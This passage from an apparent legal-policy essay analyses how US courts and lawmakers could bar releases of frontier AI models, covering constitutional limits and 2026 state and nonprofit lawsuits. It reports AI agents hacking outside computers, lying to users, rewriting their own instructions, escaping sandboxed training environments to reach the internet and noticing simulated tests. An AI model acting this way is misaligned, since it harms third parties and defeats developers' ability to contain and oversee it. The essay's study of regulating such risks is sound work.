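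If a court did treat a model as speech, it would matter a great deal whether the bar was a flat prohibition or a licensing scheme, a distinction Mark and Scher draw. To justify a flat prohibition, the government must show that publication will surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage". It failed to show that in 1971, when it tried to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. It succeeded in 1979 against a magazine article about the design of the hydrogen bomb, but only in a trial court, and it dropped the case after a newspaper published similar material.

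A licensing scheme can more easily survive a court challenge if it has clear standards, quick decisions, court review, and a rule that the government must justify each refusal. In *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (Mark, 2025), Mark and Scher thought courts might find the danger from AI too speculative to justify a flat prohibition. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose staff supervised the work, describes the analysis on the paper's page as a starting point outside the team's expertise. The break-ins of 2026 are evidence of harm, but they fall far short of irreparable damage to the nation. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, offers the most practical advice, which is to build the safeguards into any licensing law whether or not weights turn out to be speech. Thorlin (2026) warns in *The Supreme Court’s Open-Weight AI Regulation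 Gauntlet* that such a law may still be hard to defend when it covers published weights.

### Due process and authority from Congress

The Constitution also requires due process, which usually means the government must give notice of its case and a chance to answer before it takes something valuable. Mark and Scher consider this a minor obstacle to a licensing scheme but advise lawmakers to define when a developer becomes entitled to release a model. A company that has only applied for permission has a weaker claim to this protection than one whose product is already on sale.

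In an emergency, the government can stop an activity first and hold the hearing afterwards. In *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining* (1981), the Supreme Court upheld a law that let inspectors immediately stop mining that threatened the public. A mine owner could ask for temporary relief and receive an answer within five days. An AI law could work the same way, with an order that takes effect at once and a hearing within a week. The order should include details, because without them the company would have little to respond to at the hearing. The Constitution also forbids "bills of attainder", so Congress cannot pass a law that punishes a named developer without a trial. It can set rules that cover only a few companies and leave an agency or court to apply them.

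A federal agency needs authority from Congress before it can stop a release. Since *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court has required that authority to be clear for rules on questions of major economic or political importance, which surely include licensing frontier AI. In 2024 the Court also told judges to stop deferring to agencies' own readings of unclear statutes. President Biden used the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law, to demand information from AI developers. Mark and Scher think the Act would not support a release bar, because Congress wrote it to secure supplies, not to withhold products.

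Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* predicted in June 2026 that courts would quickly block mandatory approval of models without a statute to support it. The Commerce Department had at least an arguable basis for its directive in export law, which covers some transfers of technology to foreign nationals, including those inside the country. But export law is poorly suited to a model that is as dangerous when Americans use it as when foreigners do. A state legislature does not need authorisation from Congress, though Congress can override its laws.

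Even a clear federal law could be slow to use. According to Mark and Scher, White House review of a proposed rule can take up to 90 days, public comment another 30 to 60, and review of the final rule up to 90 more. The total could reach 240 days, not counting the time the agency needs to draft the rule and answer comments. By comparison, Anthropic gave partners its first Mythos model in April 2026 and released Mythos 5 in June. Congress could shorten the procedure, or put the main triggers in the statute and leave only technical details to the agency.

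### Objections to release bars

A bar on new models leaves old ones running, and the old ones may be worse. Suppose the invented developer's previous agent breaks into outside computers in 8 of every 10,000 runs, against 5 for the new one. At 2 million runs a day, a 90-day bar on the new agent would cause

(1,600 − 1,000) × 90 = 54,000

extra break-ins. This is a realistic worry, since some of Anthropic's newer models misbehaved less often than an older one in its simulated attack, although they had also noticed that the attack was simulated. A sensible order would let a developer replace a model with one that independent testers find safer, and would exempt security fixes. The comparison has to include the worst the model could do as well as how often it misbehaves, because a new agent that breaks in less often but can disable a power grid is no improvement.

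Release bars also don't restrict a company's internal use of its models. Chatham House objects that restrictions just before release do not slow the frontier of development. David Janků adds, in the Centre for Future Generations' *Why we should regulate AI before development*, that a dangerous model can be stolen or get out by accident even if its developer decides not to deploy it. He wants governments to require safety guarantees before training begins. The worst known break-ins came from internal tests, so this objection is correct about the risk that most alarms the critics. But it supports extending an order to internal use more than it supports having no order, because release still multiplies the number of runs and the number of people who can misuse the model. An order that covers internal use needs an exception for the safety tests that the developer must pass to have the bar lifted.

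Critics also argued that the June actions would help competitors. RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warned that limits on release could slow American innovation and help Chinese developers win foreign markets. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* reported that other companies, including some in China, had or would soon have capabilities like those of Mythos. If so, withholding one model gains a few months. That time is useful if defenders use it to repair their systems, but Mythos was one of the tools they were using for those repairs.

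The effect on domestic competition depends on the type of measure. Much of the deterrent effect of a bar on one developer comes from sending its customers to rivals, but this backfires if the rivals are less careful. The remedy is to hold every developer to the same standard, so that customers cannot move to an equally dangerous product. A licensing system may instead become a "competitive moat" that protects established firms, according to AEI's *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy*. Anthropic's revenue and spending thresholds would spare most start-ups but miss a small company that copies a dangerous model cheaply. None of this answers the wider argument that a foreign rival will win the race, which depends on how much is lost through a delay and what the delay prevents.

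The objection best supported by the events of 2026 is that officials will misuse the power. The James Madison Institute points out that a government that can block a company's revenue can extract concessions, including on what a model may output. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the administration's system "arbitrary" and "post-hoc". Anthropic was already in a legal dispute with the Defense Department, so outsiders could not tell whether the directive was about safety, and that doubt would remain even if every official had acted in good faith. The Cato Institute (2026) took the episode as a reason for Congress to legislate. The Center for American Progress would give the president a temporary power to restrict a model, with mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and possibly a congressional vote to override him.

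Sudden orders may also discourage companies from sharing what they know. A lawyer asked in Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* why a developer would collaborate with government testers if it thought their results were wrong and the consequences drastic. A legal standard based on knowledge raises a similar worry, that companies will be punished for investigating, but the worry is greater with a bar because a bad result could block a developer's whole next product. Making testing compulsory would help because developers could not opt out. Giving them a short time to correct the fault before any bar begins would also help, as long as the danger is not immediate.

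### What a drafter must decide

Lawmakers first have to choose what triggers an order. If the trigger is recklessness, the government has to investigate who knew what while the dangerous model stays in use. Danger, or breach of a specific duty, is quicker to prove and fairer to apply to companies with different internal practices. Fault is more useful for deciding how severe the order should be. A regulator has reason to require an outside monitor for a developer that hid its test results, while a developer that made an honest mistake may only need to correct it.

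A legislature can let a court, an agency or the president decide whether to stop further releases. Courts are independent but slow, and judges have little technical knowledge. An agency can employ experts and act within hours, but its leaders usually answer to the president. Anthropic suggests using both, with an agency issuing a temporary order and a judge confirming or canceling it. The judge's deadline should be days, because a company can permanently lose customers in a month.

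An order is most likely to do unnecessary damage by covering too much. In the invented example, the danger comes from an agent that can reach outside computers. An order could forbid the developer to release agents with internet access but still let it sell a model that edits documents. A bar on all "further models" would stop both, and might also stop a smaller model that poses no danger. The drafter must specify whether the order covers internal use, and should treat published weights more strictly than hosted access because nobody can recall weights once they are published.

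A fixed-length ban like Rite Aid's is predictable, but the danger may end sooner or last longer. An open-ended suspension like Cruise's can last as long as the danger does, but an official can prolong it by doing nothing. One compromise is a bar that expires after 90 days unless the government returns to court and shows that the danger continues. Government inaction would then end the bar instead of prolonging it, though a court might allow the release of a dangerous model if the agency prepares its case badly.

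Proof for lifting the bar is the hardest part to write, because too strict a test turns a suspension into a ban. Suppose the order requires the invented developer to show, with 95% confidence, that its agent would cause no more than one break-in a day, or one in 2 million runs. As before, 6 million test runs without a break-in would be enough. But imagine that the developer has already made its agent twice as safe as the order demands, with a true rate of one in 4 million. It should expect 1.5 break-ins during the test, and its chance of seeing none is

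e^(−1.5) ≈ 0.22.

The developer would fail 78% of the time even though it had complied. To have a 95% chance of passing, it would need an agent nearly 60 times safer than the limit requires. A longer test is fairer, because with 21 million runs and five break-ins allowed, the public gets the same 95% assurance and the developer's chance of passing rises to about 57%. The order also has to name an independent tester and prevent the developer from repeating the test until it passes by chance.

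## The 2026 lawsuits asking courts to stop new models

Courts can already grant injunctions, so plaintiffs who want to stop new AI models do not have to wait for Congress. Florida, eight other states and four nonprofit groups brought cases in 2026 that could lead to such an order. The plaintiffs rely mainly on consumer-protection law and public nuisance, which legislatures and judges developed to deal with false advertising, polluted rivers and blocked roads.

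### Florida against OpenAI and Sam Altman

The Florida Attorney General sued five OpenAI companies and Altman on 1 June 2026 in the circuit court for Highlands County. Four of the ten claims relied on the Florida Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act. The others were negligence, gross negligence, two forms of strict liability for a defective product, fraud and public nuisance. Most of the evidence concerned ChatGPT giving users advice on violence and suicide, teenagers using it compulsively, its false answers and the collection of children's data. Florida asked for damages, penalties of up to $10,000 for each wilful violation, and a permanent injunction against the practices it described, but did not ask the court to stop new models.

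OpenAI moved the case to federal court, arguing that it raised a federal question because Florida had cited the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act. The case went to Judge Aileen Cannon, and in July Florida asked her to send it back (WQCS, *OpenAI lawsuit lands in Fort Pierce federal court before Judge Aileen Cannon*, 2026). Florida had prepared for the move to federal court by disclaiming any federal claim in its complaint. By mid-September a federal judge had returned the case to state court (Dickerson, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*, 2026).

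On 28 September Florida asked the Highlands County court for a temporary injunction, which would last until the trial, to stop OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails. According to Stan, the state also wants the court to keep minors in Florida off ChatGPT, and to stop OpenAI from collecting young children's data without parental consent, overstating the product's safety, and designing the chatbot to use first-person language or prolong conversations.

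To support its request about new models, Florida relies mostly on evidence that became public after it sued. It cites the Hugging Face break-in, an attack on the RubyGems coding service, attempted attacks on US government websites, and an Axios report that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of incidents. OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told Walker and Lotz that the company wanted to work with states on policies for "the entire AI industry — not just one company". The motion was still pending in mid-November, according to a Reuters report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026).

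OpenAI can easily object that the motion asks for relief the complaint does not request, which Florida courts generally do not grant. Florida can answer that it already objected in the complaint to OpenAI offering a dangerous product "without adequate safety testing", and that releasing an untested model would repeat the offence. It could also amend the complaint.

### Has OpenAI endorsed the injunction?

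Florida argues that OpenAI and Altman have "publicly endorsed" the order it wants. Its lawyers write that the defendants "have asked the government to tie them to the mast", as Odysseus asked his sailors to do before they passed the Sirens. Perry (2026) reports in *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI* that Uthmeier also says OpenAI has admitted it cannot regulate its own technology.

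OpenAI has endorsed restraint. On 18 August, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, it disclosed early evidence that its next model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in its safety framework. On 25 September it announced that it had paused training of its latest models. It was the company's second halt in three months, and it promised to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" (Condon, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, 2026). The pause came after a research model exploited a configuration error that month to gain limited internet access (Reuters, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*, 2026).

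OpenAI announced the pause three days before Florida filed its motion, so the motion did not cause it. Bot Mutiny puts the pause after "Florida's filing", which is correct only if that means the June complaint. The pause ended within a month. On 23 October OpenAI said it had resumed reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and internal use of its most advanced models. It had tightened security and cut off internet access for frontier training, according to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*.

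A company can support limits on its whole industry and still oppose an order that binds it alone. Public statements are also not legal consent, which would require an agreed order like McNeil's. They may still help Florida, because a judge has to consider how much an injunction would hurt OpenAI, and OpenAI has shown that it can stop for four weeks when it thinks it should.

OpenAI decided for itself when its safeguards were good enough to end the pause, while Florida wants someone independent to make that decision. In *W. T. Grant*, the Supreme Court held that defendants cannot end a case simply by stopping the conduct, since they would then be free to start again. OpenAI did resume, though it can argue that it fixed the fault first.

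### Eight more states against OpenAI

On 14 October Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in its own state courts. AP's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) reported that at least eight states had sued, and quoted Iowa's attorney general, Brenna Bird, who accused the company of hurting children and lying to Iowans. The states rely on their consumer-protection laws.

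Most of the states' evidence is about ChatGPT. They say it gives dangerous medical advice, encourages paranoia and coaches people to kill themselves or others. Arizona alleges that it has sometimes discouraged teenagers from telling their parents what they had shared with it. The states also accuse OpenAI of creating agents that hacked into companies, lied to users and wrote themselves new instructions. They say OpenAI could foresee these harms but led the public to believe it tested ChatGPT adequately.

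The states want changes to how ChatGPT treats its users, and some reportedly also want limits on models that improve themselves. Those limits are harder to fit into consumer law because a model still in training has no consumers.

OpenAI replied that it had built protections for children and was reviewing its "misaligned models", and that it had found nothing close to the July incident. AP noted that all the allegations may predate August, when OpenAI introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers. That could weaken the case for an injunction, because an injunction governs future conduct. But in October Common Sense Media, a watchdog group, said that some of the new protections did not work as intended. Bot Mutiny mentioned no ruling in these cases when it described the litigation in mid-November.

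The states may get more from a settlement than from a trial. In August Meta settled claims by nearly every state over teenagers' use of social media, agreeing to pay $18 billion and strengthen its child-safety measures. A company that settles can accept conditions that a judge has no power to impose, so a settlement could include limits on self-improving models even if consumer law does not cover them.

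### Four nonprofits against five developers

On 12 November, Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and The Alliance for Secure AI sued in San Francisco Superior Court. The defendants are Anthropic, Google, Meta, two OpenAI entities and two SpaceX companies that develop AI. One of the plaintiffs' lawyers is Matthew Platkin, a former attorney general of New Jersey.

The groups rely on California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits any "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent" business practice. Bot Mutiny lists five practices that they call unlawful:

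- having AI systems improve themselves in repeated rounds
- building AI that matches or far exceeds human ability
- putting advanced AI into use despite a risk of catastrophe
- releasing agents that break into other people's computers
- releasing AI that may slip out of its developer's control

They also argue that this conduct is a public nuisance, citing the agent incidents of 2026 and executives' warnings. Besides the statements by Amodei and Musk, Irreplaceable Education Fund and its co-plaintiffs quote Altman's 2015 remark that AI would probably "lead to the end of the world" but that "there will be great companies created" in the meantime. They also quote Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, on the need to keep humanity in control of superintelligence. Altman's remark sounds like a dark joke and proves little, but Zuckerberg's shows that even the executive least associated with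 such warnings accepts that loss of control is a real concern.

The groups want a judge to bar the defendants from developing or deploying more capable AI systems, and to stop AI systems from autonomously conducting or directing research into such systems, according to EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026). Meta declined to comment, and the other companies did not immediately respond. As of 13 November, no defendant had filed an answer and no court had ruled.

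This order would be broader than Florida's but fairer in one respect, because it would not send OpenAI's customers to Anthropic or Google. It would still not bind foreign companies or American ones that the groups did not sue. Its weakness is the phrase "more capable", because a new model may be better than its predecessor at coding but worse at chemistry, and the judge would need a way to decide whether the order covered it. Like any bar on new models, the order would leave existing ones in use, though the groups say these are "already autonomously breaking the law".

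### Where recklessness appears in the claims

Florida accuses Altman of "reckless and willful conduct", and Idaho blames OpenAI's "reckless behavior". Neither state has to prove recklessness to obtain an injunction.

Only one of Florida's ten claims, gross negligence, requires something like recklessness. In that claim, the state alleges that the defendants acted "in reckless disregard" of injuries and that their conduct amounted to conscious disregard of, or indifference to, people's lives and safety. Even there, it says they knew or should have known of the danger. Florida seeks damages for gross negligence and reserves the right to ask for punitive damages, but it bases its request for an injunction on other claims.

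Florida's consumer law also sets a low bar for a "willful" violation, which can bring a civil penalty. A violation is willful even if the company only should have known that it was misleading people or treating them unfairly. A company that carelessly failed to notice that its advertising was misleading would qualify, so this standard is closer to negligence than to recklessness. Idaho's consumer law has a similar standard, which covers a business that knows it is committing a listed practice or would know if it took due care.

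The nonprofits do not need to prove recklessness for their main claim either. California courts describe the Unfair Competition Law as a form of strict liability, because a plaintiff does not have to show that the business meant to do wrong. But when plaintiffs call a practice "unlawful", they borrow the rule it breaks from another law, which may require a particular state of mind. California's computer-crime statute punishes "knowingly" entering a computer system without permission. If the nonprofits borrow that statute, they may have to show that a developer knew about the intrusions, which brings back the difficulties with premise 1.

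The plaintiffs therefore rely little on premise 4. They accuse the developers of recklessness for emphasis and because it may influence how a judge weighs the case, but they argue for premise 5 on other grounds.

### Routes to an injunction without recklessness

Deception is the easiest claim to prove because the states can compare OpenAI's public advertising with what the product does. It also supports the narrowest court order. If the offence is calling ChatGPT safe, OpenAI can comply by no longer calling it safe and continue building models.

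Unfairness claims cover more conduct. Florida uses much the same test as the FTC did against Rite Aid, and one common California test also has the judge weigh a practice's harm against its usefulness. A judge who applied either test to the release of a dangerous model would consider much the same question that premise 3 raises, but not whether the developer was aware of the risk. The California law also allows an injunction against anyone who "proposes to engage" in unfair competition, so the nonprofits do not have to wait for a release.

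Florida's statute has two limits that could help OpenAI. It does not apply to claims for personal injury or death, which may exclude some of the most serious allegations. It also covers only unfair conduct in "trade or commerce", which the legislature defined as advertising, soliciting, providing, offering or distributing goods and services. Selling access to a model fits that definition, but training one that nobody can buy yet does not obviously fit. The statute therefore supports a bar on release better than the bar on development that Florida has requested.

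Public nuisance has no such limit, and its purpose is to stop a continuing harm to the public. But judges have been wary of using it against manufacturers. In *Penelas v. Arms Technology* (2001), Miami-Dade County sued gunmakers and asked the court to make them redesign their guns. A Florida appeals court upheld the dismissal and regarded the request as an attempt to regulate firearms through the courts. OpenAI could likewise argue that Florida is trying to regulate AI models through the courts. One good reply for Florida is that a gunmaker loses control of a gun when it sells it, whereas OpenAI runs its agents on machines it controls.

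California courts have been more favorable to plaintiffs. In *People v. ConAgra* (2017), an appeals court upheld a nuisance judgment against companies that had promoted lead paint for use inside homes decades earlier, and the companies had to help pay for removing it. The court required proof that they had known of the danger when they promoted the paint. Such knowledge is more than the Unfair Competition Law normally requires, but it is not enough for recklessness, which also depends on whether the risk was justified.

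### The test for a temporary injunction

A temporary injunction binds defendants who have not yet lost their case, so a plaintiff has to show more than that it has a good argument. The tests differ a little:

| Court | What the plaintiff must show |
|---|---|
| Florida state courts | A substantial likelihood of winning, likely irreparable harm, no adequate remedy in damages, and benefit to the public interest |
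| California state courts | A reasonable prospect of winning, and more harm to the plaintiff without the order than to the defendant with it; strength on one point can make up for weakness on the other |
| Federal courts | Likely success, likely irreparable harm, a balance of hardship in the plaintiff's favour, and benefit to the public interest |

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California (2025) set out the federal test for a preliminary injunction in Elon Musk's suit to stop OpenAI from becoming a for-profit company. In March 2025 the judge refused the injunction but offered an early trial on part of the case. An early trial may also be a more realistic goal for the plaintiffs seeking to stop new models than a freeze that lasts for years while their case goes on.

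Public bodies have an advantage in seeking injunctions. In *Ware v. Polk County* (2005), a Florida appeals court presumed irreparable harm because a local government was enforcing the law to protect the public. California courts make a similar presumption for public bodies but not for nonprofits. Private plaintiffs in California must also promise to compensate the defendant if the court later decides that the injunction was wrong. For five of the richest AI developers, the compensation could run to hundreds of millions of dollars, which few charities could guarantee.

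Harm has to be likely before the trial, not at some time in the future. Suppose that each release carries the 1-in-700 risk of disaster calculated from Amodei's 25% estimate, and that the five defendants release 20 frontier models before the trial. The chance of a disaster in that period is

1 − (1 − 1/700)^20 ≈ 2.8%.

A federal judge would probably not consider that harm likely. A California judge could give the risk more weight because the loss would be so great, but would need better evidence than an estimate from an interview, divided evenly among 200 models. Break-ins by AI agents are much more likely to happen before a trial. But damages can compensate for most break-ins, so they count as irreparable only when they endanger life or expose private information.

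In *American Hospital Supply v. Hospital Products* (1986), Judge Posner, who also decided the case of the leaking tank car, expressed this weighing as a formula. A judge should grant the order if

P × (harm from wrongly refusing) > (1 − P) × (harm from wrongly granting),

where P is the chance that the plaintiff will win at trial. In the invented example, a 90-day delay would save outsiders $180 million and cost the developer and its users $300 million. The judge should then grant the order only if P is above 300/480, or 62.5%. If release also carried a 1-in-1,000 chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe, wrongly refusing would cost $1.18 billion, and P would only have to exceed about 20%. State judges do not have to use this formula, and many judges dislike it. It does explain why the plaintiffs emphasise catastrophe so heavily, since it can make up for an uncertain legal theory.

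Florida's evidence supports some of its requests much better than others. The allegations about children in Florida support an order about those children. But the agent incidents took place mainly during training or data gathering, and the best-known victims were a company, some federal agencies and Australian public bodies. A judge could accept all of this evidence and still ask what irreparable harm Floridians will suffer before the trial. News reports are also usually hearsay, so Florida may need witnesses or internal records to prove the tens of thousands of incidents. It can use OpenAI's own publications more easily, because courts generally admit a party's own statements as evidence against it.

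### Standing for the nonprofits

A plaintiff needs standing, a personal stake in the case that entitles it to sue. State attorneys general have standing because statutes authorise them to act for the public. Until 2004, anyone could also sue for the public under California's Unfair Competition Law. Voters changed the law that year, after some lawyers had used it to demand settlements from small businesses over trivial violations. A private plaintiff must now have lost money or property because of the unfair practice.

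The loss can be small. In *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), a doctors' association objected to an insurer's policy on referring patients to doctors outside its network. The association's staff spent 200 to 250 hours responding to the policy, partly by advising doctors. The California Supreme Court held that this was enough to establish a loss. An organisation can count staff time spent responding to a threat to its existing mission, but not time spent preparing the lawsuit.

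Public Citizen or Heat Initiative could probably meet this test if their staff put aside other work to warn consumers about the agents or to help people harmed by chatbots. The defendants will ask which company's conduct caused which expense. A group that spent money responding to Anthropic's incidents would not obviously have standing against Meta. Money spent responding to existing products is also weaker support for an order about systems that nobody has built. The groups' best answer is that the companies are already developing those systems and that their own staff are already working on the response.

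Four environmental groups brought similar claims in *Sierra Club v. Exxon Mobil*, which was before a federal court in California in 2025. They accused Exxon of misleading the public about recycling and sued for public nuisance and unfair competition over plastic pollution. Groups that organise beach clean-ups can point to plastic they have had to pick up, whereas the AI groups mainly fear a catastrophe that has not happened. This difference matters especially for nuisance, because under California law a private plaintiff can sue over a public nuisance only if it suffered a special injury, different in kind from everyone else's. Extinction would injure everybody in the same way, which may be one reason the AI groups' complaint is titled as a claim under the Unfair Competition Law, with nuisance as one of the ways the conduct is allegedly unlawful.

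Exxon, which has its headquarters in Texas, could also move the environmental groups' case from state to federal court on the ground that the parties came from different states. The AI developers would find this harder, because a defendant generally cannot use that ground in its home state, and Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all have their headquarters in California. The choice of court matters because federal courts are stricter about standing. In *FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024), the US Supreme Court held that an organisation cannot create standing by choosing to spend money opposing a defendant's actions.

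### Can one state's court stop development everywhere?

A court can order a defendant under its authority to do something in another state, but whether it should depends on which law it is enforcing. In its complaint, Florida asked the court to stop OpenAI from continuing its practices "in the State of Florida". The state now wants to stop training that takes place elsewhere.

The US Supreme Court has repeatedly held that a state may not punish a company for conduct that was lawful where it took place. But states have wide power over what companies sell within their borders, even if the effects reach much further. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Court upheld a California law that banned the sale of pork from pigs kept in very small pens, although almost all the farms were in other states. By analogy, a Florida judge would have a stronger legal basis for forbidding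 OpenAI to offer Floridians any model trained without independent safeguards. OpenAI could then withdraw new models from Florida and continue operating elsewhere. If enough large states did the same, it would have to change its training or give up much of its market.

The San Francisco court has a stronger claim to authority over AI development, because most of the defendants make their main decisions in California. SpaceX's AI companies may contest that authority. But if the judge ordered a worldwide halt, a single trial court would be setting national AI policy against the president's wishes. According to Condon, Trump told reporters in September that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", though that remark has no legal effect on a state court. Congress could override state law, but in 2025 the Senate removed a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget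 bill.

Judges in nine states could also each set different conditions for OpenAI's next model, and the company would have to satisfy the strictest or stay out of some states. It reasonably complains that it needs one rule for the whole industry, but this is an argument for legislation and does not show that the states misread their existing laws.

### Are judges suited to set safety conditions?

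In another case, OpenAI has argued that courts should stay out of the subject altogether under the political question doctrine, which leaves certain decisions to the elected branches, according to MLex's *OpenAI defends motion to dismiss Hawaii lawsuit over safety commitments* (2025). A Hawaii lawyer had sued over what he or she called an "imminent and potentially irreversible" risk to the state's residents. The doctrine is a stronger defense against a demand that a judge decide how fast AI should advance than against a claim that an agent hacked a computer.

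California courts have shown similar restraint. In *Alvarado v. Selma Convalescent Hospital* (2007), a patient sued under the Unfair Competition Law to make nursing homes employ enough staff. The appeals court declined to hear the claim because deciding how many nurses each home needed was a complicated job for the state's health department. The AI companies can argue that judging a frontier model is even harder. The comparison is imperfect because no California agency can approve or refuse frontier models, so a judge who declined the case would not be leaving the job to a regulator.

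Courts are most comfortable with orders they can easily check. In April 2026 a woman told a San Francisco court that her former boyfriend had used ChatGPT to harass her. Judge Harold Kahn ordered OpenAI to keep the man's account blocked until a hearing on 6 May, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026). The order covered one user's account for about three weeks, and OpenAI had already suspended that account.

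"Independent safety guardrails" is far vaguer. Florida's rules require an injunction to describe the forbidden acts in reasonable detail, because a company that disobeys can be punished for contempt of court. The judge would have to decide what a guardrail is, who counts as independent, and what evidence would be enough. Judges have appointed experts and monitors to help supervise prisons, school systems and antitrust settlements. A judge could also appoint a monitor for an AI developer, provided the monitor had staff who understood the systems and no financial tie to a competitor.

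A judge could also base an order on the precautions OpenAI says it already takes. *Securing our frontier model training environment*, which OpenAI published on 23 October, describes training frontier models in an offline environment behind several layers of isolation and using the company's strongest models to look for ways out. Those models found some, including escapes from hardened virtual machines and new paths to the internet. A court could order OpenAI to keep training offline, repair each known escape route and, after a breach, let an outside expert check the repairs before work resumes. OpenAI already does much of this voluntarily, so the order would add little burden, and it would cover training, the stage at which the worst known break-ins happened. It would fall far short of the freeze the nonprofits want, but OpenAI would need the court's permission to relax those precautions.
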